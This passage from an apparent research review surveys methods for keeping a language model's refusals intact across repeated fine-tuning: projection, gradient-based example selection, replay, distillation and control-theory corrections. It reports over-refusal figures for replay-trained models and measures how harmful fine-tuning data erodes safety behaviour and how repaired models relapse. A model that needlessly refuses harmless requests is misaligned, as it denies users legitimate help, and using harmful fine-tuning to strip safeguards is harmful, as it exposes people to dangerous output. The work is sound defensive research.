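Fixed directions did nothing to preserve factual accuracy, while directions recalculated every five steps preserved it completely. This supports the objection, but the MMLU score was highest with fixed directions. The difference in factual accuracy may also come from noise, because each calculation uses a small random batch of reference examples, and the fixed version relied on a single batch while the others used many. Testing fixed directions calculated from all the reference examples would show how much of the loss came from outdated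 directions and how much from noise.

Other results suggest that old directions can still be useful. O-LoRA never recalculates the directions from earlier tasks, and it still reduced drift over four rounds. SPF recalculates at every step and remained effective for 20 epochs, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with a fixed version, so this result doesn't show that recalculating was necessary. Recalculating is still the safer choice if the developer has even a few reference examples, since it requires only moderate extra computation.

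### Choosing which examples to learn from

Another way to limit drift is to leave the update rule alone and filter the data. Bach and colleagues select examples from each batch as follows:

1. Calculate the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean. About 68% remain.
2. Calculate the gradient for each remaining example and measure its length (the gradient norm).
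3. Train on the examples whose gradient norms are closest to the median, keeping a fifth of the original batch.

They based this on their separate test with Dolly, which compared a random fifth of the data with other fifths. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate was 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 5.8% after training on those nearest the median, and in between after training on the random fifth. The ranking was the same for LLaMA.

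The next table gives results for the four-round sequence. Each cell shows the average attack success rate, then the average task score, both in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 46.5 | 16.6 / 54.2 |
| Random selection | 31.1 / 58.9 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 11.8 / 55.0 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 / 55.7 | 23.3 / 47.9 | 6.8 / 58.8 |
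| Gradient-based selection | 10.2 / 60.9 | 18.3 / 46.4 | 6.0 / 58.1 |

Gradient-based selection had the lowest attack success rate for every model, although it beat O-LoRA by less than a point on Qwen3. O-LoRA had the better task score on LLaMA and Qwen3. It also added only 3% to the training time, compared with 51% for gradient-based selection, because the latter calculates a separate gradient for each candidate example.

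Part of the benefit comes from training on less data. Selecting examples at random achieved almost half of the reduction in the attack success rate for LLaMA but only about a fifth for Qwen2.5, so the choice of examples mattered much more for Qwen2.5.

The advantage held when Bach and colleagues changed the order of the datasets for LLaMA. With medicine before maths, the attack success rate was 1.0% with gradient-based selection, 1.2% with O-LoRA and 7.8% with random selection. With reading comprehension second and maths last, the rates were 0.8%, 4.0% and 15.5% respectively. As with the KL penalty, the order seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods.

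#### What the large gradients have in common

The examples with large gradients mostly didn't match the way the model normally writes. In the 10,000 Dolly examples that Bach and colleagues examined, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the low-gradient group. Many of the high-gradient examples came from classification and question-answering tasks with short answers. An aligned chat model tends to reply in full sentences, so it gives a one-word answer a low probability even when it can answer the question correctly. The average loss per token was 5.23 in the high-gradient group, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.5%. In the low-gradient group it was 1.67, or about 19%.

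This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that models drift less when they train on answers they were already fairly likely to give. It also suggests going further by choosing the examples with the smallest gradients. When Bach and colleagues did so, the attack success rate fell to 8.4% for Qwen2.5, 13.3% for LLaMA and 3.0% for Qwen3, while task scores dropped by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

However, gradient norms partly reflect answer length. If the loss is an average over tokens, the gradients from a 200-token answer largely cancel one another, which can't happen with a one-word answer. Selecting examples by answer length might therefore work nearly as well and take almost no compute. The loss filter in the first step might also account for some of the benefit. Bach and colleagues tested neither possibility.

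The filter also compares examples only with others in the same batch, so it always keeps a fifth of them, even if every example is harmful or badly matched. If a company wants its model to give one-word labels, the filter is likely to discard the examples that teach this most directly.

#### Why clipping did not help

Gradient clipping limits the influence of large gradients with less computation. If a gradient is longer than a limit c, the program shrinks it to length c without changing its direction. On Qwen2.5, lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%, and a limit of 0.1 gave 32.4%.

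Bach and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from what the examples teach, not from the size of the steps. But standard gradient clipping is a weak test of this because it shrinks the average gradient for the whole batch, which doesn't change each example's share of that average. An example with a gradient norm of 16.8 still has about four times as much influence as one with a norm of 3.9. They also used AdamW, which cancels much of clipping's effect by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradients. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging would be a better test.

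### What the methods need, and how long they might last

The table compares the data each method requires and the longest test of it.

| Method | Stored data | Recalculates? | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | None, only the old matrices | No | 15 tasks for accuracy, 4 rounds for refusals |
| Projection by Sun and colleagues | Up to 200 examples per ability | Every 5 or 30 steps | SFT followed by DPO |
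| AlignGuard-LoRA | Harmful prompts to check the directions | Apparently not | Before and after fine-tuning |
| SPF | One refusal | Every step | 20 epochs on one dataset |
| Gradient-based selection | None | Every batch | 4 rounds |

All five methods can run on a non-repeating stream because they act during the current round and don't need earlier tasks to recur. O-LoRA and gradient-based selection also need no alignment data, but neither contains any information about which behaviour to preserve. If a new dataset taught bad behaviour through long, fluent answers, the gradients could be moderate, and the gradient-based filter would then keep those answers.

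Long streams could cause different problems for each method. O-LoRA uses up directions with each task. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and LoRA matrices of width 32 has room for 128 tasks at right angles to one another, and every task after that must overlap with earlier ones. A model that learned one new task a week would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

SPF doesn't run out of directions, but small errors can add up. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected rise in the refusal loss after T updates is at most

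L_s η (fall in the task loss) + ½ L_s L η³ T σ²,

where η is the learning rate, L_s and L limit how sharply the refusal and task losses curve, and σ² measures the noise in the gradients. In a stream, both terms grow with every round, because each dataset brings a new task loss to reduce and more updates. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The proof also assumes that the projection removes the whole first-order effect on refusals, whereas ten directions from one example leave some of it in place.

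## What can be regained by training again on earlier alignment data?

Even if no dataset in the stream recurs, a developer can use replay, which mixes stored alignment examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, into each new dataset. In short fine-tuning runs, a few hundred such examples have kept attack success rates close to zero, but the protection weakens as training continues. Models also tend to relearn a lost behaviour faster than they first learned it, whether that behaviour is refusal or misbehaviour.

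### How replay works

In its simplest form, replay minimises

L(θ) = (1 − α) L_new(θ) + α L_align(θ),

where L_align is the SFT loss on the stored examples and α sets their weight. A KL penalty calculated on maths problems can miss a loss of refusals, but L_align rises as soon as the model becomes less likely to refuse the stored requests.

The best α varies between tasks. When Zhang and colleagues varied it for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly wide range of values worked for code but only a narrow range worked for maths, and some tasks' ranges barely overlapped. A developer might therefore have to tune α again for every new dataset.

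Dark experience replay (DER) stores each request x and its refusal, along with z, the aligned model's raw token scores. It adds λ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² to the loss, where f_θ(x) is the current model's scores. This works like a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model, except that the prompts call for refusals. The scores take up a lot of space. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 100-token refusal has 3.2 million scores. A developer who keeps the aligned model can recalculate them instead of storing them.

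A-GEM (average gradient episodic memory) uses the stored examples only to check each update. If the gradient on the new data conflicts with the average gradient on the stored examples, A-GEM removes the conflicting part by orthogonal projection. Otherwise it trains on the new data alone.

Refresh Learning is meant to stop the model from memorising the stored examples. Before each ordinary training step, it takes a small noisy step that makes the model slightly worse at the new task. It divides this step by the Fisher information for the alignment data, so the weights that matter least to refusals move most.

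### How well replay protects refusals

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with three that don't replay earlier data: elastic weight consolidation (EWC), Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and MagMax. LwF penalises changes in the model's last hidden layer, measured on the new data. MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps the larger of two total changes from the base model, the one after alignment or the one after fine-tuning.

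The researchers aligned LLaMA2-7B themselves, using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for three epochs on school maths, film reviews or Python code. The replay methods stored alignment examples equal to 5% of the new data, or 250 examples for maths or reviews and 500 for code. The table shows the attack success rate after training on harmless data, then the task score, both in per cent.

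| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

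Refresh Learning had the lowest attack success rate on every task but lost 8 points of accuracy on film reviews. A-GEM arguably offered the best trade-off, since it did not reduce performance on two of the tasks. Most of the other performance losses are too small to rank the replay methods by. The code test, for example, has only 164 problems, and the gap between DER and plain SFT is three problems.

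When 10% of the training examples were harmful, the ranking changed. A-GEM's attack success rates rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, while DER's stayed below 6%. The next table shows the rates for maths as the harmful share increases, including those for Lisa, an older method that alternates between new data and alignment data.

| Method | 0% harmful | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
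| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| LwF | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |

Alssum and colleagues recommend DER as the best balance of safety and task performance. This recommendation is reasonable for data that may contain harmful examples, although DER did not have the lowest rate on any task with harmless data or with 10% harmful data. LwF's apparent robustness to 10% harmful data is doubtful because five of its six main results across the three tasks are identical to the decimal place with and without the harmful examples, which looks like a copying error.

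Models trained with replay also refused more harmless requests than those trained with plain SFT, a drawback the task scores don't measure. After training on maths with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests with DER and 18.0% with Lisa, compared with 1.3% after plain SFT. The comparison doesn't include the aligned model before fine-tuning, so replay may have preserved needless refusals instead of adding them.

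The store of earlier alignment data can be small. Cutting it from 250 examples to 50 raised DER's attack success rate on the same data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that ten examples were enough to restore refusals after an attack.

However, these results come from a favourable setting. The stored examples came from the same dataset that had aligned the model, but a company that builds on another developer's model usually has no access to its alignment data. The alignment was also unusually fragile, since three epochs of fine-tuning on maths raised the attack success rate to 66%. Each model went through only one round of fine-tuning, so the experiment didn't test replay over a stream of new data.

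### Lisa and the problem of long training

In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) first alternated between training a model for some steps on alignment data and for some steps on a user's data. After plain SFT on film reviews with 10% harmful examples, an automatic moderator flagged 51.6% of Llama2-7B's responses to harmful requests (its harmful score). Splitting the steps equally between the two kinds of data lowered the score to 46.0%, but giving alignment data only a tenth of the steps lowered it only to 48.4%.

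The researchers blamed "excess drift", meaning that the weights moved too far in each phase and undid the work of the previous one. Lisa therefore adds a proximal term to both phases:

alignment phase: minimise L_align(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖²

user phase: minimise L_user(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃‖²

Here w_t and w̃ are the weights at the end of the preceding phase, and ρ sets how strongly the term holds the model near them. Averaged over five datasets in which between 0% and 30% of the examples were harmful, the harmful score was 48.3% for plain SFT, 46.1% for alternation alone and 39.6% for Lisa. The proximal term without any alignment data gave 32.5%, but accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. Most of Lisa's protection therefore came from limiting how far the weights moved rather than from replay. On entirely harmless reviews, Lisa scored 34.9% and plain SFT 34.6%, so Lisa gave no benefit,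 though there was hardly any drift to prevent.

The reference in the proximal term moves with the model, so the term slows drift but doesn't limit how far the model can eventually drift. Suppose one number w describes the model, the alignment loss is ½w² and the loss on the user's data is ½(w − 1)². If ρ = 9, each phase trains to completion and w starts at 0, then w reaches 0.10 after one cycle, 0.34 after five and 0.52 after twenty. A short test would therefore make the method look far more protective than it is. The convergence theorem for Lisa is consistent with this, because it guarantees that training approaches a stationary point of the two losses combined, which need not be the aligned model.

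Later experiments found this weakness in practice. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, showed that Lisa's harmful score rose with a higher learning rate, more epochs or more examples. When 20% of the film reviews used for training were replaced by harmful examples, the harmful score was 54.0% with 2,000 examples and 64.3% with 3,000. The model trained on 2,000 was safer partly because it had not yet learned the task, as its accuracy was only 49.5%, compared with 91.2% for the model trained on 3,000.

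Zhang and colleagues tracked the effects of replay for longer. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B after 5, 10 and 20 epochs. The initial rate was 1.5%.

| Training data | Plain SFT | Simple replay | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 97.6 → 100 | 25.4 → 36.3 → 64.7 | 12.0 → 26.5 → 55.8 |
| School maths | 7.6 → 9.4 → 14.5 | 4.5 → 8.4 → 13.5 | 4.2 → 6.4 → 11.9 |
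| Database code | 28.5 → 36.4 → 45.0 | 20.0 → 28.0 → 38.5 | 14.8 → 21.2 → 32.4 |

Simple replay barely helped after 20 epochs of maths. Mistral and Qwen showed the same steady rise between 5 and 20 epochs. These results are much worse than those in *Unforgotten Safety*, where Lisa kept the rate at zero after three epochs of harmless maths. The amount of training probably explains part of the difference, but the origin of the stored data may explain more, because Zhang and colleagues started from models that other companies had aligned with their own data.

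Unsuitable alignment data could make a model less safe. In tests with *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing such defences, models fine-tuned on harmless data with Lisa had attack success rates of up to 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA training. Lisa did better than plain LoRA only when much of the data was harmful. If a model already refuses well, training it on less careful refusals from another source might make it worse, though the benchmark does not isolate this cause.

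### Why lost behaviour comes back quickly

A developer could wait until behaviour has drifted and then retrain on alignment data, instead of replaying that data throughout. Huang, Chen and Dong tested how quickly this works by adding a third stage to their reversal experiments, in which they trained the models on safe answers again. They varied the length of the first stage, the original safety training.

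To make the comparison fair, the researchers began the third stage from checkpoints with nearly equal safety scores, all close to the score before any safety training. Models with more training in the first stage became safe again faster. They call this the rehearsal priming effect. They also found it with film reviews, whether the models first learned to write positive or negative text.

Their theory of rebound and driving forces explains how two models with the same score can differ in this way. Suppose both models refuse 10% of harmful requests, and every refusal in the alignment data has the same wording. The first model might use that wording in 80% of its refusals and the second in 20%. If neither model uses it in harmful answers, the driving force in the simplest version of the theory is four times as strong for the first model.

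So a developer who trains on alignment data again after several rounds of fine-tuning may need much less training than the original alignment took. But the experiment reversed safety training by training on its direct opposite, and the models had little alignment to begin with. It doesn't show how much priming would remain after a long series of unrelated datasets.

#### Repaired models can relapse

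The same effect works in reverse. When Huang, Chen and Dong trained their repaired models on bad advice again, the broad misbehaviour returned within a few training steps, and it returned faster in models that had originally trained on bad advice for longer.

A behavioural test after the repair would not reveal this vulnerability, because a repaired model can score the same as one that never misbehaved, so the developer would need to know the model's training history. If one round clearly caused serious misbehaviour, going back to the weights from before that round is safer than repairing the damaged model, but the developer then has to repeat all the useful training since. Huang, Chen and Dong did not test whether harmless data could also trigger a relapse.

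### Learning from an earlier checkpoint

A developer can also restore behaviour by using an old version of the model as a teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes how the AI company did this after training Qwen3-8B on its internal documents. The fine-tuned model, or student, writes an answer to a prompt, and the earlier checkpoint calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for a token is

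log p_teacher − log p_student.

If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. On average, this reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Because the student is trained on its own answers, training corrects the mistakes it actually makes.

Thinking Machines measured knowledge of the documents with its own questions and instruction following with a benchmark called IF-eval. Scores are in per cent.

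| Model | Document questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the model had lost in the mixed training. Its score on document questions also rose, even though the distillation prompts came from a general chat collection unrelated to the documents. Thinking Machines suggests that better chat skills helped the model use what it knew.

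The 30% of chat data was a kind of replay. Thinking Machines did not have Qwen's original training data, so it had the original model write new answers to chat prompts. No proportion of this data, even 100%, fully preserved instruction following. In a further test, even SFT on a model's own answers reduced its score at every practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it changes the weights. The stored answers then no longer match what the model would write, and the errors build up. On-policy distillation avoids the problem of outdated answers because the student keeps writing new ones.

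The method should restore refusals if the prompts include harmful requests, but Thinking Machines tested only instruction following. Thinking Machines proposes alternating between new data and distillation to update models continually, but did not test more than one cycle. The checkpoint would also need to stay fixed. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports good results over several tasks when the current model, given a demonstration in its prompt, acts as its own teacher. However, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that a related form of self-distillation caused larger drift in both the weights and the responses. That form could also amplify formatting quirks, as teacher and student reinforced each other.

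### Same examples, fresh examples or the same teacher

Replaying the same stored examples is the easiest way to restore repetition, but the model may memorise them. Once it gives a stored refusal a probability of 0.999, that refusal adds only 0.001 to the loss and has almost no corrective effect, even if the model has begun to comply with other harmful requests. Memorisation could be one reason replay became less effective over Zhang and colleagues' 20 epochs, though they did not test this. A developer should at least measure drift on requests that are not in the store.

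Fresh examples of the same kind avoid this problem. Some indirect evidence that they can guide a correction comes from Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, which studies how the order of training affects a model. Training on source A and then B gives different weights from training on B and then A. Sweeney tried to move the first model, θ_AB, to where the second, θ_BA, had ended up. Each iteration drew new batches from both sources and calculated

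b = H_B g_A − H_A g_B,

where g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on each source. To leading order, b is the direction in which the two models differ. The program then changed the weights from θ to θ − γb, with

γ = ⟨θ − θ_BA, b⟩ / ⟨b, b⟩.

Within 20 iterations, this closed about 90% of the difference in test loss for five of six pairs of sources. The sixth pair diverged, but its initial difference was close to the measurement noise.

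The formula for γ uses θ_BA, so the method works only if the developer already has the model that the correction is meant to produce, and copying that model would be simpler. Knowing θ_BA also ensures that no step moves the weights further from it, whatever the direction of b. Sweeney also ran a more relevant check that does not depend on knowing θ_BA. For each of three models, Sweeney listed the 20 tokens whose scores b affected most. Directions calculated from entirely different batches shared 93% to 97% of these tokens, compared with 35% to 49% for random directions. Fresh data from the same source therefore carry much of the same information. But the sources were kinds of text such as code and news, and Sweeney did not measure alignment.

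Distillation only has to reuse the teacher, since the prompts can be new each time and the student writes the answers. The number of prompts may also matter little. In a maths experiment, Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 answers to a single problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on a competition benchmark. Training refusals might require more varied prompts, since the model should recognise many kinds of dangerous request.

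### If old data cannot be stored

A developer who has to delete the alignment data but can keep the aligned model loses relatively little. Staff can write new harmful requests, and the old model can supply refusals for replay or act as the teacher in distillation. The checkpoint for a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes. LwF needs the checkpoint but no alignment prompts, and it worked well on harmless data in Alssum and colleagues' experiment. It failed when 20% of the data was harmful, so it is a poor choice for unscreened data.

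A developer who can keep only a summary of the old data could use EWC, which stores Fisher values and the earlier weights, but this left the attack success rate at 44.8% after fine-tuning on maths. Keeping a single refusal example worked far better in Zhang and colleagues' tests of safety-preserving fine-tuning.

Recovery is hardest when a developer has only the latest weights. The model can generate refusals to use for replay, but only for requests it still refuses, so this can't restore what it has already lost. People or another model then have to write new alignment examples, based on a written description of how the model should behave.

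## When does correcting from the last round's error converge?

Replay normally adds a fixed share of alignment data, however much the model has drifted. A developer can instead measure the error after each round and make the next correction proportional to it. If the task repeats exactly and the corrections don't overshoot too far, the error shrinks to zero. If the rounds differ, the error settles at a level that depends on how much changes from one round to the next. In sequential fine-tuning, it helps that the drift is still in the weights when the developer applies the correction. But the theory assumes that the model responds predictably to corrections, which nobody has established for language models.

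### Correcting a task that repeats

Iterative learning control (ILC) took shape in the early 1980s. It lets a welding robot aim further right after a weld lands too far left. Arimoto, Kawamura and Miyazaki (1984), in *Bettering operation of dynamic systems by learning*, called it a "betterment process". They assumed that engineers could run a machine repeatedly, quickly and at low cost, from the same physical starting conditions each time.

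Xu and Tan (2003), in *Linear and Nonlinear Iterative Learning Control*, begin with the simplest case. A machine's output is y = gu, where u is the command and g, the gain, is how strongly the output responds to it. If r is the target, the error in run k is e(k) = r − y(k), and the next command is

u(k+1) = u(k) + q e(k),

where the engineer chooses q. The next error is then

e(k+1) = r − g u(k) − gq e(k) = (1 − a) e(k), with a = gq.

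The correction strength a is the fraction of the error that one correction removes. After k runs the error is (1 − a)ᵏ times the original, so it shrinks to zero if |1 − a| < 1, which means a lies between 0 and 2.

The same calculation applies to a simple fine-tuning problem. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse 30% of a fixed list of borderline requests. Every month, the developer fine-tunes the same aligned model on the same dataset, mixed with example refusals. The first month's mix has 1,000 refusals, and the resulting model refuses 22% of the requests, an error of 8 points. Suppose every 100 extra refusals in the data raise the rate by 5 points. The table shows what happens if the developer adds different numbers of refusals for each point the rate is too low, and removes the same number for each point it is too high.

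| Refusals added per missing point | a | Error in successive runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

At a = 1.5 the developer overshoots every time, but by less each round. At a = 2.5 each overshoot is larger than the last, and the refusal rate swings from 22% to 42%, then to 12%, then to 57%.

The developer needs only a range for g. Xu and Tan assume that g lies between two known positive limits, and they set q to 1 divided by the upper one. If 100 extra refusals raise the rate by between 2 and 8 points, the developer can assume 8 and add 12.5 refusals per missing point. Then a is between 0.25 and 1, and an error of 8 points falls below 1 point within eight runs even in the worst case. g must be positive, because if extra refusals lowered the rate, every correction would increase the error.

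### What has to stay the same

The calculation assumes that every round repeats the same trial with the same target. *Machine learning based iterative learning control for non-repetitive time-varying systems* (Chen, Jiang and Charalambous, 2021) adds that every run must have the same length, the rule for updating the command must stay fixed, and the system must be stable.

If the system changes, g changes, and so does a. If the target or the disturbance changes between runs, the last run's correct command will be wrong for the next run. The starting state matters because commands take time to act. If a robot arm starts 5 millimetres from the beginning of its path, no command can remove that error at the first instant.

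Meng and Zhang (2022), in *Fundamental Trackability Problems for Iterative Learning Control*, call a target trackable if some command would produce it exactly. They prove that ILC can reach a target perfectly only if it is trackable. If no number of refusals would bring the developer's model to exactly 30%, no choice of a will get it there. *End-to-End ILC for Repetitive Untrackable Tasks* (2026) derives the error that remains in such cases. The commands stop changing, as they do when learning succeeds, but the error stays at a fixed, nonzero value. So a developer can't conclude that the model has reached the target just because the number of refusals has settled.

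Altın, Willems and colleagues write in *Iterative Learning Control of Iteration Varying Systems via Robust Update Laws* that assuming nothing varies between runs is unrealistic but works well in practice when the variation is small. Sequential fine-tuning breaks this assumption in every round.

### When the target or the disturbance moves

Suppose a disturbance d(k) adds to the output in round k, and the target r(k) can change as well. The error then follows

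e(k+1) = (1 − a) e(k) + c(k), with c(k) = [r(k+1) − r(k)] − [d(k+1) − d(k)].

If the target and the disturbance together change by at most δ per round, and a is no greater than 1, an error of size E becomes at most (1 − a)E + δ. The two are equal when E = δ/a, so

|e(k)| ≤ (1 − a)ᵏ |e(0)| + δ/a.

With a starting error of 8, a = 0.5 and δ = 1, the upper bound on the error falls from 8 to 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and approaches 2. For a between 1 and 2, the long-run bound is δ/(2 − a) instead, because overshooting adds more error.

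If the target rises by δ every round, the error reaches δ/a, because each correction responds to a target that has since moved. A developer who knows the trend can add it to the correction in advance. Control engineers use the term "high-order internal model" for a rule that describes how targets or systems change between runs, and *Robust Tracking of Nonrepetitive Learning Control Systems with Iteration-Dependent References* (2021) uses one to follow a target that differs in every run. However, Altın and colleagues knew of no research on whether physical systems naturally follow such rules. A stream of unrelated datasets may not follow one either.

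The limit isn't very reassuring at the rates of drift researchers have measured. In the three-round sequences by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, Llama's attack success rate rose by as much as 24.6 points in one round. With δ = 24.6 and a = 0.5, the theory guarantees only that the rate will stay within about 49 points of its target.

The average rise was smaller, at about 9.2 points per round. If every round added that much and the developer corrected half the error each time, the error would settle at 18.5 points just after each new dataset and 9.2 points just after each correction. Correcting 90% of it (a = 0.9) would lower these to 10.3 and 1.0 points. The developer should therefore test and correct the model before releasing it, not wait until the next update. These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that new data add the same amount of drift whatever the current rate.

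### Theorems for systems that do not repeat

Control theorists have proved more general results in which the system itself may also vary. In the theorem by Altın and colleagues, the system's response in each run stays within a distance ρ of a known response P, the target stays within ζ of its usual value, and the disturbance is never larger than D. The command follows

u(k+1) = Q u(k) + L e(k),

where Q and L are fixed. For every response H that the system might have, Q − LH must shrink any command to at most γ times its size, with γ < 1. The error then eventually stays within

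[ ‖L‖(‖P‖ + ρ)/(1 − γ) + 1 ] × ( ρ‖ū‖ + ζ + D )

of the error in the case where everything repeats. Here ū is the final command in that case, and ‖·‖ measures size.

For a single number with a fixed response, Q = 1 and a at most 1, the term in square brackets equals 2. So if the target and the disturbance together stay within 1 point of their usual values, the error ends up within 2 points of zero for any such a. Because of the term ρ‖ū‖, small changes in the system matter more when the command is large. For example, with 1,000 refusals in the data, a drop in their effect from 5 to 4.9 points per hundred refusals would by itself shift the refusal rate by 1 point.

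Altın and colleagues also prove that if all the variation goes to zero, the error approaches its value in the repeating case. Meng and Moore (2017), in *Convergence of iterative learning control for SISO nonrepetitive systems*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for systems with one input and one output. Under those conditions, the error stays bounded if the variation is bounded, and converges to zero if the variation settles down. Meng and Zhang extend the bounded-error guarantee to systems with many inputs and outputs, and show that the bound shrinks to zero as the variation does.

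An error can be bounded and still be large. Zuliani, Balta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Learning Predictive Control for Constrained Uncertain Systems*, point out that robust versions of iterative learning control (ILC) tolerate disturbances that don't repeat but don't counteract them. For fine-tuning, the theorems are useful mainly because they warn of what would make correction unstable.

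#### Changes that accumulate

Requiring every run to stay close to a known response rules out slow change that builds up. Chen, Jiang and Charalambous object that many real systems change this way. For example, a stroke patient's arm responds less as the muscles tire, and a battery loses capacity with use. In the refusal example, suppose the effect of 100 extra refusals gradually rose from 5 points to 25 while the developer kept adding 10 refusals per missing point. The correction strength would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, and a procedure that had worked for months would start to make the error grow.

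Their solution is to re-estimate the system from each run's data and base the next correction on the new estimate. This works if the system changes only a little between one run and the next. They tested it on a simulated robot that followed the same path 100 times while its dynamics changed. The average error fell over the first few runs and then fluctuated between 0.01 and 0.1 millimetres, compared with 0.1 to 1 millimetre for a standard ILC method and for ordinary feedback.

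The simulated robot still returned to the same starting point and followed the same path, so the experiment relaxed only the assumption of a fixed system. Each run also provided 200 time steps of data for estimating six parameters, whereas a round of fine-tuning might provide only one new score for each behaviour.

Other methods don't need a fixed starting point or path. *Iterative learning control of multivariable uncertain nonlinear systems with nonrepetitive trajectory* describes one that converges even if the duration, scale and end points of the path differ between runs. It relates the runs to one another by transforming the time scale. Nobody knows of a similar transformation from a maths dataset to a medical one.

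### Random disturbances

If the disturbances are random and independent, correcting from the last error can help or do harm, depending on whether the system resets between rounds. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Iterative Learning Control (ILC)* distinguishes ILC, in which every run starts from the same state, from repetitive control, in which each run starts where the last one ended.

Suppose first that the system resets and the command is already right, so that the only error comes from a random disturbance with variance σ². The developer can't tell that the error is random and changes the command in response. By the next round that disturbance has gone, and the change in the command adds an unnecessary error to the new disturbance. If V is the variance of this added error, then in the long run

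V = (1 − a)² V + a² σ², which gives V = aσ²/(2 − a).

Adding the variance of the new disturbance gives a total of 2σ²/(2 − a). *Sparse Iterative Learning Control with Application to a Wafer Stage* (Oomen and Rojas, 2017) proves this as a special case of a more general theorem. Full correction, with a = 1, doubles the variance. A smaller a adds less noise but takes longer to remove any error that repeats.

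Now suppose that the system doesn't reset and each disturbance v(k) stays in it, as drift stays in a model's weights. The error follows

e(k+1) = (1 − a) e(k) + v(k).

Without correction, every round adds σ² to the variance, which grows without limit. With correction it settles at

σ² / (1 − (1 − a)²).

The table gives the long-run variance of the error in both cases, as a multiple of σ².

| a | System resets | Errors carry over |
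|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

For example, if each round of fine-tuning shifts a model's refusal rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points, the error after 25 uncorrected rounds has a standard deviation of 10 points. Correcting half of the last round's error in each round keeps the standard deviation at 2.3 points.

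When errors carry over from one round to the next, correction can work even if no dataset repeats, because the developer is repairing damage that is still present and doesn't need to predict what the next dataset will do. The developer still needs a stable target and a correction whose effect on the model is known.

Suppose a developer restarts from the original aligned model every month and fine-tunes it on new data. Each restart discards the previous month's weights, and the drift with them. Adjusting the number of refusals in the training data in response to that drift helps only to the extent that different months' data have similar effects.

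#### Noisy measurements

Both calculations assume that the developer measures the error exactly. If errors carry over and each measurement adds independent noise with variance ν², the long-run variance becomes

(σ² + a²ν²) / (1 − (1 − a)²).

Testing a model on 100 randomly chosen requests gives a standard error of 4 points if the true rate is 20%. With that measurement noise (ν = 4) and σ = 2, the error has a standard deviation of 4.7 points when a tenth of the measured error is corrected each round (a = 0.1), 3.2 points at a = 0.4 and 4.5 points at a = 1. Correcting all of the measured error is hardly better than correcting a tenth of it, because much of it is noise.

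Engineers often choose the strength of the correction with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a prediction according to how uncertain each is. *Learning Dynamic Swing-Up of an Inverted Pendulum using Remote Magnetic Actuation* (2026) combines this filter with ILC to teach a magnetically driven device to swing a pendulum upright. The filter treats measurement noise and real changes in the disturbance between trials as separate sources of variation. A developer could estimate both for a language model by testing it on several samples of requests and repeating some fine-tuning runs with different random seeds.

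### The total cost of following a moving target

The limit δ/a depends on the largest change in any round, so one large jump raises it permanently. Online learning theory, which studies decisions made in a sequence of rounds, uses the total change instead. Its main measure is dynamic regret, which is the learner's loss in each round minus the loss of the best choice for that round, summed over all rounds.

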